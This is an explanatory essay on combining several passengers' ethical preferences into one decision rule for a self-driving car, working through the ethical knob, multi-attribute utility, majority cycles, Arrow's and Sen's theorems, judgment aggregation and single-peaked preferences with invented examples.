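# Combining the ethical preferences of several passengers into one decision rule for a self-driving car

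## The problem: several passengers, one car, one decision

The software that steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car also divides risk between the people in the car and third parties, meaning anyone outside the car whom its decisions may harm. People disagree about how to weigh the safety of the two groups, and some writers on law and ethics have proposed that the passenger should decide. This is simple enough with one passenger, but three passengers may give three different answers, and the car can take only one action at a time. Somebody therefore has to choose an aggregation rule, which is a procedure that turns the passengers' preferences into either one decision or one joint way of weighing harms.

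Social choice theory, a branch of economics and political theory that developed around elections and committees, studies procedures for combining several people's preferences into one decision. Much of it applies to the car. But a car travelling at fifty kilometres an hour cannot postpone a decision until its passengers agree, as a committee can, so it needs both their preferences and the rule for combining them in advance.

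### Why the car needs a rule in advance

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an introductory book chapter, assumes that even sophisticated automated vehicles will still crash. It treats how much risk to accept, and who should bear it, as ethical decisions that no human driver will be able to oversee. The vehicle has to act on instructions that programmers wrote beforehand, on what it learned from data, or both. Driving based on learned behaviour still involves weighing harms. If engineers train a system on recordings of human drivers, and it then squeezes past cyclists whenever a lorry is coming the other way, it is following an unwritten policy about whose risk to raise.

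Crashes in which every option harms someone are rare, but much of the philosophical writing focuses on them. Himmelreich (2018) argued in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* that ordinary crosswalks, turns and intersections pose harder and broader questions. One of his examples is speed. A car going faster than walking pace cannot avoid hitting a child who runs into the road at the last second, but walking pace is far too slow for people who need to get somewhere. Whatever speed the engineers choose, they trade the safety of people outside the car against the mobility of its passengers.

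Passing distance involves a similar trade-off. In *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026) use a car overtaking a cyclist as their case. Leaving more room lowers the cyclist's risk but may bring the car nearer to oncoming traffic, and waiting behind the cyclist delays the passengers.

Passengers can compromise on an everyday choice such as speed. If some prefer 30 kilometres an hour and others 50, the car can drive at 40. In an emergency, passengers who disagree about whether to swerve have no such middle option, because they may all consider half a swerve worse than either a full swerve or none.

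### One person's preferences as a formula

Each person's preferences must be in a form that software can use before they can be combined. One such form is a preference function, a formula that scores each action the car could take by how bad that person judges its consequences to be. The car then takes the action with the lowest score.

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagined a car with a simple three-position knob. In the egoistic mode, the car always saves its passengers, however many people outside die. In the altruistic mode, it always sacrifices its passengers to save others. In the impartial mode, all lives count the same and the car minimises deaths, with a default or a random draw to settle ties. The knob matters only when a passenger's life is at stake. If the choice is between several pedestrians and one bystander, the car minimises deaths in every mode.

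Three positions are enough as long as the car can tell for certain who will die. Real roads offer only probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues turned the knob into a continuous dial. A person's position on it is that person's setting, *w*: the weight between 0 and 1 that he or she puts on harm to people in the car. The rest, 1 minus *w*, goes to harm to people outside. At a setting of 0.6 the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the passenger values a life in the car one and a half times as much as a life outside it. To score an action, the car multiplies each weight by the probability of the harm:

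$$\text{score} = w \times p_{\text{inside}} + (1-w) \times p_{\text{outside}}$$

Contissa and colleagues consider only cases in which each action endangers one side, so one of the two terms in each action's score is always zero. In their example, swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 probability of killing someone outside. At a setting of 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the 0.9 is lowered to 0.7, going straight scores 0.28 and the car goes straight. With an impartial passenger's setting of 0.5, the car would still swerve in this second case, because a 0.5 probability of a death is lower than 0.7.

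A dial like this also permits settings that few people would defend. At 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 10% risk of death, because the pedestrian's death scores 0.05 and the risk to the passenger scores 0.095. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this, and they leave the limit on selfishness to each legal system.

Passengers care about more than deaths. *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* (Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2022) builds a much more general preference function. The paper starts from a tree of objectives for automated driving, adds attributes for measuring each objective, and combines the measurements into a single number with a multi-attribute utility function. Higher utility is better, whereas lower is better for the scores above. *Towards Acceptance of Automated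 Driving Systems* (Jamson, Risvas and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the original, lists eleven objectives, including fuel use, trip time, discomfort, and damage to infrastructure and to the manufacturer's reputation. It lists injuries and deaths separately for people inside and outside the car.

The function that they recommend is multiplicative. For two attributes the standard textbook form is

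$$U = k_1u_1 + k_2u_2 + K\,k_1k_2\,u_1u_2$$

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ rate the outcome on each attribute from 0 to 1, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the weights, and *K* is a constant that follows from the weights. If *K* is zero, the formula is a plain weighted sum, like the knob's. Otherwise the value of doing well on one attribute depends on how the outcome rates on the other. A person's ethics can enter such a function at several points, since somebody has to choose its form, the objectives, the ways of measuring them and the weights. Ríos Insua and Naveiro (2023), in *Matemáticas y vehículos autónomos*, give the plainest case: whoever puts equal weights on the safety of the car's own passengers and of those in other vehicles takes an egalitarian view.

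Jamson and colleagues describe a simulation in which a car's decisions depend on the weights given to trip time, safety inside the car and safety outside it. A hypothetical regulator caps injuries and deaths over a given distance, counting people inside and outside the car alike. When inside safety has a weight of 0.1, the car meets the caps if trip time also has a weight of 0.1, but exceeds them if trip time has a weight of 0.2 or more. The regulator therefore recommends 0.1 for trip time, 0.1 for inside safety and 0.8 for outside safety. A manufacturer hoping to sell more cars then raises inside safety to 0.7 and lowers outside safety to 0.2, and the car no longer meets the caps. If the two safety scales cover the same range of harm, this is equivalent to moving the knob from about 0.11 to about 0.78.

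Ríos Insua and Naveiro mention that any interested party can adapt the model's weights to their own view, such as an owner who wants a short trip or an insurer who cares more about safety. Jamson and colleagues expect a regulator to limit the range of weights, a manufacturer to sell the car with a recommended baseline, and the car's operator to adjust that baseline, which may make the operator more liable. Each party decides alone, within the limits set by the one before. This process has no step that combines the weights of two people with an equal claim to the controls, such as two passengers in the back seat.

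There was also no accepted way to check the result. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) says a car's utility function should fit the interests of passengers, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and residents, among others, but reports finding no research on how to measure that fit.

### Adding up harms and combining views

Adding up the harms people would suffer is easy to confuse with combining passengers' preferences, because both involve a sum over people. Contissa and colleagues add up harms by multiplying the score for one person by the number of people at risk. If their first example had four passengers in the car and two people outside, swerving would score 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 and going straight would score 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, so the car would go straight instead of swerving.

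Contissa and colleagues compare adding with a rule that the philosopher Derek Leben drew from John Rawls's theory of justice, under which the car compares actions only by the outcome for the person each would treat worst. Suppose that going straight gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three bystanders a 0.6 chance. The car should go straight under addition, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 rather than 1.8, but swerve under Leben's rule, because the highest risk to any one person is 0.6 rather than 0.9. Contissa and colleagues reasonably find this hard to accept. Someone who did not know which of the four people they would be would face a 22.5% chance of death if the car went straight and a 45% chance if it swerved.

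That whole dispute, however, is about one person's preference function. The sum includes the four passengers as people a crash could injure, but the weight of 0.6 on their lives comes from the one person who turned the knob. Each of the four may have an opinion about what the weight should be, and combining those opinions is a separate task. In that task the passengers count as judges, whether or not they are also possible victims. The injuries of people outside the car count in every passenger's formula, but those people have no setting of their own. Whether they should have one is a question of standing, which means whether a person's preferences count at all.

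Researchers can also combine people's views without much discussion of how. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) pooled the choices of 89 students to derive a function of six attributes with one set of weights. A car can use this function directly, but pooling is itself an aggregation rule, and a different rule could have produced different weights from the same choices.

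### Ana, Ben and Chloe

We can compare such rules using a small invented case. Ana, Ben and Chloe are riding in one self-driving car, with knob settings of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The car can only swerve, which carries a 55% risk of serious injury to one occupant, or stay in its lane, which carries a 45% risk of the same injury to one cyclist. The knob's formula, in which lower scores are better, gives the following preferences.

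| Passenger | Setting (*w*) | Score for swerving | Score for staying | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.36 | Swerve |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.27 | Swerve |
| Chloe | 0.9 | 0.495 | 0.045 | Stay |

In Ben's row, for instance, the scores are 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 for swerving and 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 for staying. The two scores are equal at a setting of 0.45, so anyone below that would swerve and anyone above it would stay. An impartial passenger, at 0.5, would stay in lane, like Chloe, because that makes an injury less likely. Ana and Ben accept a somewhat higher chance that someone gets hurt to spare the cyclist.

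If Ana were alone in the car, her low setting would risk her own safety for a stranger's. With others in the car, the passenger who gets hurt may be Chloe, who wanted the opposite.

The case also shows that the two tasks are separate. Suppose swerving put all three occupants, rather than one, at a 55% risk. Adding up the harms triples the scores for swerving, to 0.33, 0.66 and 1.485. Ana would still swerve, but Ben, with the same setting as before, would now stay because the facts have changed. Ana and Chloe would still disagree.

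The example assumes that the car has a personal ethics setting, which lets the user choose how the car weighs harms. Some ethicists instead prefer a mandatory ethics setting, where law or regulation requires all cars to weigh harms in the same way.

An aggregation rule can use only the passengers' rankings or also the scores in the table. Ranking, or ordinal, information is the order in which a person puts the options. It doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben, since both put swerving first. Numerical, or cardinal, information consists of scores that also show how strong a preference is. The gap between the two options is 0.25 for Ana, 0.05 for Ben and 0.45 for Chloe, so Ben is close to indifferent and Chloe has the strongest preference.

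Concluding that Chloe cares nine times as much as Ben requires a further assumption, interpersonal comparability, which means that different people's scores share a common measure. If all of Chloe's scores were divided by ten, in this case and every other, she would still make the same choices, so nobody could tell from her choices which set of numbers is right. This difficulty is hard to see in the table because the formula makes each person's two weights add up to 1. That puts all three passengers on one scale by convention, without anyone having measured how much Chloe cares compared with Ben.

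## Theory: what goes wrong when passengers' rankings are combined

If nobody can tell whether Chloe's and Ben's scores are on the same scale, the car's designers can keep only the rankings, as elections do. The best-known theorems of social choice theory are about rules that combine rankings. Their results are encouraging when the car has two options and mostly discouraging when it has three or more.

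### Two options: majority rule

Ana and Ben want the car to swerve and Chloe wants it to stay in its lane, so under majority rule it swerves. In 1952 Kenneth May gave a formal argument for using majority rule in such cases by proving that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. List describes these conditions in *Social Choice Theory*, a survey of the field. The rule must produce a decision for every combination of votes (universal domain). It must treat the passengers alike, so that swapping Ana's and Chloe's votes does not change the decision (anonymity). It must treat the options alike, so that if everyone reversed their vote, the decision would reverse too (neutrality). Finally, if a passenger's vote shifts towards an option, the decision must not shift away from it, and any tie must be broken in its favour (positive responsiveness).

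Any other rule for two options therefore breaks at least one condition. Letting the car's owner decide breaks anonymity, and keeping the car in its lane unless all three passengers vote to swerve breaks neutrality. List thinks a bias toward one option is sometimes justified, as when a jury presumes innocence. One could defend a presumption for staying in lane because other road users expect it.

May's theorem allows ties, but a car cannot act on a tie. If four passengers split two against two, any fixed tie-break favours either an option, which violates neutrality, or a person, which violates anonymity. A random draw avoids both problems, though passengers may not like a car that decides at random.

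A more basic complaint is that Ben's vote cancels Chloe's even though Ben is nearly indifferent. List reports a supporting result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that total utility is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. But setting those weights requires comparing gains and losses between people, which the use of rankings was meant to avoid.

Majority rule is enough for choosing between two options, but a car closing on a cyclist may be able to brake, swerve left, swerve right or combine these. Its makers cannot know in advance which manoeuvres will be possible in an emergency, so they need a rule for any number of options. The obvious extension of majority rule is to hold a majority vote on each pair.

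### Three options: the majority cycle

Suppose the car can make three manoeuvres, X, Y and Z, and rates each from 0 (none) to 2 (severe) on three concerns.

| Manoeuvre | Injury to occupants | Injury to others | Breach of traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This example adds a third concern, so three weights per passenger replace the knob settings. Each passenger puts 0.8 on one concern and 0.1 on each of the others. Ana cares most about people outside the car, Ben about traffic rules and Chloe about the occupants. Chloe's score for X is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. As before, lower scores are better.

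| Passenger | X | Y | Z | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Y, Z, X |
| Ben | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | Z, X, Y |
| Chloe | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | X, Y, Z |

Suppose a car carrying Ana, Ben and Chloe must choose between manoeuvres X, Y and Z. Ben and Chloe prefer X to Y, Ana and Chloe prefer Y to Z, and Ana and Ben prefer Z to X. Whichever manoeuvre the car chooses, two of the three passengers prefer the same alternative. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each passenger's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of majority cycle in 1785.

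Holding the votes one after another hides the cycle without removing it. The programmer who sets the order of the comparisons determines the manoeuvre, perhaps without intending to. If the software first compares X with Y and then compares the winner with Z, the result is Z. If it starts with Y and Z, the result is X, and if it starts with Z and X, the result is Y.

Three people can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, leaving out ties, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If all were equally likely, a cycle would occur in one case in 18. List notes that cycles become more common as the number of people or options grows, but that quite small systematic departures from "equally likely" can make them much rarer. With an odd number of passengers, cycles cannot occur if the options lie on one shared scale and each passenger likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from a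 favourite point. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the three rankings in a cycle fit no such scale.

The cycle above is a minor problem by itself. Each manoeuvre is one passenger's first choice, another's second and another's last, and the scores for each also add up to 3.0. The passengers' preferences don't favour any of the three, so the car might as well pick one at random. The more important question is whether a better rule than pairwise voting would give sensible results in every case.

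### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked this question in 1951. He listed conditions that a good voting rule should meet and asked which rules meet them, instead of testing rules one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions, which apply to the car as follows.

- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule returns a result for any rankings that the passengers might have. The engineers write it before they know who will get in.
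- *Social ordering:* the result ranks the manoeuvres from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle. The car can then take the highest-ranked manoeuvre still open to it.
- *Weak Pareto*, the Pareto condition for strict preferences: if every passenger strictly prefers braking to swerving, the joint ranking puts braking above swerving.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the order of braking and swerving in the joint ranking depends only on how each passenger orders those two. What the passengers think of mounting the kerb makes no difference.
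- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no passenger whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule for combining the rankings of two or more people into a joint ranking satisfies all five conditions. The result holds even for a fixed group of passengers and a fixed set of three manoeuvres, so it does not depend on the variety of traffic situations.

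*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) gives a proof for three people that checks every candidate rule. It assumes that nobody is indifferent between two manoeuvres. Independence means that the rule ranks each pair of manoeuvres using only who prefers which of the two. Suppose the rule puts X above Y when Ana and Ben prefer X and Chloe prefers Y. Now let Ana and Ben both rank X, Y, Z while Chloe ranks Y, Z, X. X still comes above Y by independence, and Y comes above Z because all three prefer it. To avoid a cycle, the joint ranking must put X above Z, where Ana and Ben again disagree with Chloe. Repeating this step shows that whichever side prevails on one pair prevails on every pair that divides the three people in the same way.

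The rule now depends only on whether Ana, Ben and Chloe each get their way when the other two both oppose them. That makes three yes-or-no questions with eight possible combinations of answers, so only eight rules are left to check.

| Who prevails when alone | Number of rules | What the rule amounts to | Can it produce a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | Majority rule | Yes |
| Everybody | 1 | Minority rule | Yes |
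| Exactly two passengers | 3 | The opposite of what the remaining passenger wants, unless all agree | Yes |
| Exactly one passenger | 3 | That passenger is a dictator | No |

The rankings in the previous example produce a cycle under majority rule and the reverse cycle under minority rule. Another kind of rule goes against one passenger, say Chloe, whenever the three disagree. This also produces a cycle if Chloe ranks the options X, Y, Z, Ana ranks them Y, X, Z, and Ben ranks them X, Z, Y. All three prefer X to Z, so the rule puts X above Z. They disagree about the other two pairs, so it goes against Chloe and puts Z above Y and Y above X. The remaining rules are those under which exactly one passenger, say Ana, wins when alone against the other two. When Ben or Chloe stands alone, Ana is on the winning side, so she always gets her way. Only rules that give one passenger this power avoid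 cycles.

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) uses a different argument for larger groups. Everyone begins with Y in last place, so the joint ranking must also place it last. The passengers then move Y to the top of their own rankings one at a time. Geanakoplos shows that the joint ranking can never place Y between first and last, so a single passenger's move must take it from last to first, and that this passenger is a dictator.

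Arrow proved only that every non-dictatorial rule meeting the other conditions breaks down for some set of rankings, not that it breaks down often. The political scientist William Riker read too much into this when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The word "dictator" is also misleading, because a dictator in Arrow's sense need not influence anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee member who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. In a group of three voting by majority, this member is always on the winning side and so counts as a dictator.

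Most replies to Arrow reject one of his conditions. Arrow himself required an unrestricted domain only when nobody knows anything about the preferences in advance. A manufacturer could offer passengers only settings that never lead to a cycle, but Ben might then have no way to tell the car that he cares most about traffic rules.

Arrow's social ordering condition is also open to objection. The economist James Buchanan complained that Arrow expected groups to be rational in a way that only individuals can be, and a car needs to choose one action, not rank them all. Relaxing the condition helps little, however. Allan Gibbard examined rules under which strict preferences must still be consistent but ties need not be, so X may tie with Y, and Y with Z, while X ranks above Z. If the rest of Arrow's conditions hold, power lies with a group whose members can each veto any strict preference. If all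 three passengers have this veto, X, Y and Z all tie in the cycle, and so does any pair of options on which two passengers disagree, so a car programmed this way would settle most of its hard decisions by tie-break.

Another reply is that rankings contain too little information. Numerical scores can avoid Arrow's result if different people's scores are comparable. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki instead proposed that each passenger grade each manoeuvre as good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and that the car choose the one with the best median grade. With an odd number of passengers, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. However, it depends on "poor" meaning much the same to everybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies if people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade,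 so the problem of comparing Ben with Chloe remains in a milder form.

### What each voting rule gives up

Condorcet's own rule is to choose the option that beats or ties with every other in pairwise votes, but during a cycle no such option exists. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, studied voting rules with self-driving cars as a leading case. They asked whether any rule can guarantee never to pick an option that loses a majority vote to another, and cycles make this impossible. They also found that if majority preferences form a proper ranking for every set of options, many well-known rules pick the same winner, so a designer can choose freely among them. This condition may hold in a statistical model of a large population, but it cannot be assumed for three people in a car, and the rankings of Ana, Ben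 and Chloe violate it.

Plurality rule, familiar from parliamentary elections, counts only first choices. Suppose three passengers in a seven-seat car rank the options X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X and two rank them Z, Y, X. X wins with three votes to two each for Y and Z, although four of the seven passengers rank it last. Y would beat either X or Z in a two-way vote. If a lorry moves into the lane and makes Z impossible, the two passengers who favoured Z switch to Y, and Y wins by four to three.

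Plurality rule can still be defended when voters give only their first choice. Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, extended May's theorem to such ballots and found that plurality rule satisfies suitably generalised versions of May's conditions. If a car's system records only each passenger's first choice, there may be no better way to combine those choices, but this defence does not justify collecting so little information.

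The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, uses the whole ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. In a car with five passengers, for example, three might rank the options X, Y, Z and two might rank them Y, Z, X.

| Manoeuvre | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
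| Y | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| Z | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Y wins by 7 points to 6. Removing Z, which no passenger ranks first and all five rank below Y, changes the car's decision even though no passenger's preferences have changed. With two options left, a first place earns one point, and X wins by 3 to 2.

Arrow's independence condition is about changes in rankings rather than in the list of options, and the Borda count violates this form of independence too. Suppose all three manoeuvres remain available, but the two passengers who ranked Y, Z, X now rank Y, X, Z. They still prefer Y to X, yet X now beats Y by 8 points to 7.

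Mapping Ignorance's *Voting theory* (2021) defends independence because without it, whoever controls the list of options can decide the result by adding or removing one. In a car, the planning software makes that list, generating candidate paths many times a second. Without independence, changing the number of paths it considers to save computing time could change who gets hurt.

The Borda count's answer has some merit, however, because two passengers rank X last and nobody ranks Y last. Gerry Mackie has argued that Arrow's condition conflates two meanings of "irrelevant". Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln, who was not a candidate, should not have affected the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore in the American election of 2000. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and it is less obvious that opinions of him were irrelevant. By the same reasoning, the designer may be able to infer something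 about how much two passengers dislike X from their preferring even Z to it. But that inference may be wrong, since a ranking does not record the size of the gaps between options, and passengers who know the rule have a reason to rank a rival to their favourite lower than they really would.

The table compares these rules with a fixed decision-maker and with a veto for everyone.

| Rule | The cycle of Ana, Ben and Chloe | The five-seat car | Condition it violates |
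|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | No winner | X | Social ordering |
| Plurality | Three-way tie | X | Independence; weak Pareto |
| Borda count | Three-way tie | Y | Independence |
| One fixed passenger decides | That passenger's first choice | That passenger's first choice | Non-dictatorship |
| A veto for everyone | Three-way tie | Y above Z; X tied with both | Social ordering |

Plurality rule violates weak Pareto because it counts only first choices. If all the passengers rank X first and prefer Y to Z, Y and Z still tie with no votes each.

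The same five people with the same preferences get X from one reasonable rule and Y from another. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues more generally that society has no single aggregate ethical view for a machine to discover. Designers who hope to stay neutral by deferring to other people's ethics still have to choose how to combine them, which is itself an ethical choice. This applies to five passengers in a car as much as to a whole society.

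### Sen's liberal paradox: a say over one's own risk

A passenger might accept being outvoted on most things but still insist on deciding for herself how much danger she is in. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) considered the common complaint that majority decisions are illiberal, and proved that even a very small guarantee of personal liberty can conflict with the Pareto condition. The same conflict can arise in a car. Sen's best-known example is about which of two men, Lewd or Prude, should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, if either should.

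Ana and Ben are travelling without Chloe. The car can take a slow route that puts nobody at extra risk, or a fast one on which whoever sits in a particular seat is more likely to be hurt. Ana would prefer the slow route, but if someone must take the risk, she would rather it were her than Ben. Ben is in a hurry. He would prefer the fast route with Ana in the riskier seat, but he would sit there himself rather than take the slow route.

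| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Slow route | Fast, Ana exposed | Fast, Ben exposed |
| Ben | Fast, Ana exposed | Fast, Ben exposed | Slow route |

Suppose each passenger has the final say between the slow route and the fast route with themselves exposed. Ana chooses the slow route, and Ben chooses the fast route. Both would rather have Ana exposed than Ben, so the Pareto condition ranks the fast route with Ana exposed above the fast route with Ben exposed. These three requirements form a cycle. Taking the slow route overrides Ben's choice about his own risk, and taking the fast route with Ana exposed overrides Ana's choice about hers. Taking the fast route with Ben exposed violates the Pareto condition, because both passengers would prefer that Ana be exposed instead.

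Sen proved that no rule can accept every set of rankings, avoid cycles, satisfy weak Pareto and give each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options. His theorem does not assume independence, so it still applies to rules that avoid Arrow's theorem by giving up independence, such as the Borda count.

List reports that some writers would protect liberty only where preferences are tolerant rather than "meddlesome". This is attractive in Sen's example, where Prude's wish to keep a book away from Lewd is none of his business. It is much less attractive in the car, because Ana's preference for taking the risk herself is also a preference about what happens to Ben, and a rule that disregarded it would disregard her concern for his safety.

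Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen’s Liberalism Theorem*, suggest limiting the rights instead. A person would have the final say only where the choice does not leave others much worse off. When Ana picks the slow route over her own exposure, Ben goes from his first choice to his last. When Ben picks his own exposure over the slow route, Ana goes from her first choice to her last. If that counts as being much worse off, neither has a right to decide, which removes both the paradox and the liberty at issue. People in one car share a speed and a route, so this limit would leave them few protected choices.

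A contributor to Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) thinks Sen's argument is simply bad, because people with liberal rights are free to make contracts. In the car, Ana may refuse the exposed seat, and Ben may then choose the fast route and sit there himself. Both would prefer Ana to sit there, so she can offer to take the seat and he can accept, without either overriding the other. List mentions other critics who object to how Sen formalises rights. The contract reply fits with their doubts, since it treats a right as something a person may use or waive rather than as a fixed entry in a joint ranking.

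The contract reply seems right for seats and routes, which people can discuss before they set off. But it works only if the agreement binds Ana, who would still rather go slowly than be exposed once the car is moving. It is also no help in an emergency unless the passengers have already agreed on what to do in that type of case. Otherwise the car needs a rule that settles whose right takes priority. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can arise even if people are allowed to describe the same events differently, which was another hope for softening the paradox.

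### Voting on reasons

After a crash, investigators and relatives may ask why the car did what it did. Saying that the passengers voted for it explains little, so a designer might prefer to ask the passengers for their views on the reasons behind the decision. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe agree in advance that the car should swerve if, and only if, the cyclist is blameless and the risk to the occupants is acceptable. They then consider one type of case, in which a cyclist enters a junction just as the light turns amber and swerving would pose a given risk to the occupants.

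| | Is the cyclist blameless? | Is the risk acceptable? | Should the car swerve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each passenger follows the agreed policy, and a majority accepts each of the two reasons for swerving, but most passengers reject swerving. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. In the standard example, three judges decide whether a defendant is liable, which requires both that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it. Two judges can find that there was a valid contract, and two that the defendant's conduct broke it, while only one believes both, so the majority votes against liability.

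List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. Their theorem covers any set of questions that includes at least two logically separate propositions together with the claim that both are true. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, states four conditions that no procedure can jointly satisfy for such questions:

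- it accepts every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments (universal domain);
- the group's judgments are always complete and consistent as well (collective rationality);
- the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition (systematicity);
- all members count equally (anonymity).

Majority cycles have the same structure. Any two of the statements "X is better than Y", "Y is better than Z" and "Z is better than X" are consistent, but all three together are not. The same is true of "the cyclist is blameless", "the risk is acceptable" and "the car should not swerve". List notes that majority voting can go wrong whenever the propositions being voted on include a set of three or more like this.

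The simplest solution is to vote on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, which gives up systematicity. The car would swerve and record a coherent explanation, even though two of the three passengers, each reasoning consistently, believe it should not have swerved. List and Pettit describe a worse case, in which employees consider three reasons for giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each employee rejects a different reason, so every reason has majority support even though every employee opposes the sacrifice. A car following the same procedure could swerve even when all its passengers oppose it.

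Voting on the conclusion alone avoids this, but provides no collective reasons for the car's decision. Requiring unanimity before the group accepts any proposition also avoids inconsistency, but can leave the group without a view. The three passengers in the table above would have no collective view on the cyclist, the risk or the swerve.

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that the paradox disappears if the people can stand in one line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. Ana, Ben and Chloe cannot line up like this. Each disagrees with the other two on one of the three questions, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

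A self-driving car can also avoid this problem in a way that a court usually cannot, because the passengers need not answer every question. Traffic law could settle whether a cyclist who enters on amber is blameless. If the cyclist is blameless under the law, the passengers vote only on whether the risk is acceptable. Ana and Ben accept it, so the car swerves by two votes to one. If the cyclist is not blameless, the car stays in its lane whatever the passengers think of the risk. Voting on only one question cannot produce contradictory majorities, but Ben's vote may count toward swerving even though he thinks the cyclist is to blame.

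## Theory: one shared dial, the average, the median and the temptation to exaggerate

Arrow's theorem assumes that passengers might rank the manoeuvres in any order. Their rankings vary much less if they all use the knob's formula and differ only in their setting, *w*. Majority voting among an odd number of passengers then never produces a cycle, and at least one reasonable rule gives nobody a reason to lie.

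### Why one dial prevents cycles

Compare two manoeuvres, A and B. Let *d*ᵢₙ be the extra risk that A poses to people in the car, and *d*ₒᵤₜ the extra risk that it poses to people outside. Either can be negative. A's score minus B's score is

$$w\,d_{\text{in}} + (1-w)\,d_{\text{out}} = d_{\text{out}} + w\,(d_{\text{in}} - d_{\text{out}})$$

This is a straight line in *w*. Unless the two manoeuvres carry identical risks, it crosses zero at most once, so the preferred manoeuvre changes at most once as the dial turns from 0 to 1. For swerving and staying in lane, *d*ᵢₙ is 0.55 and *d*ₒᵤₜ is −0.45, so the difference is *w* − 0.45 and the preference switches at 0.45, as before. If A is riskier for both groups, the line doesn't reach zero for any *w* from 0 to 1, and all passengers prefer B.

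In order of their settings, the passengers are Ana (0.2), Ben (0.4) and Chloe (0.9). If Ben preferred A to B while Ana and Chloe both preferred B, the preference would have to switch between Ana and Ben and switch back between Ben and Chloe, which is impossible with a straight line. At least one of them therefore agrees with Ben, so he is in the majority on every pair of manoeuvres. The majority's ranking is the same as Ben's, so it cannot contain a cycle. The same argument works for any odd number of passengers, with the median passenger, the one in the middle of the order, in Ben's place.

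For a fuller test, suppose the car can also brake hard, with a 15% risk for an occupant and a 25% risk for the cyclist, or make half a swerve, with risks of 50% and 40%.

| Passenger | Swerve | Brake | Stay | Half a swerve | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.42 | Swerve, brake, stay, half |
| Ben | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.44 | Brake, swerve, stay, half |
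| Chloe | 0.495 | 0.16 | 0.045 | 0.49 | Stay, brake, half, swerve |

Ben and Chloe prefer braking to swerving, Ana and Ben prefer swerving to staying, and all three prefer staying to half a swerve. The majority also agrees with Ben on the remaining pairs. He is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, because someone else would be in the middle if the settings changed.

The economist Duncan Black published the first theorem of this kind in 1948. It uses the condition given earlier, that the options lie on a shared scale and each voter likes an option less the farther it is from their favourite. The 2022 survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* gives the examples of a parliament choosing a tax rate and housemates setting a thermostat. Manoeuvres do not always fit this pattern. On a scale of steering angle, half a swerve lies between staying and swerving, but Ana and Ben like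 it less than either.

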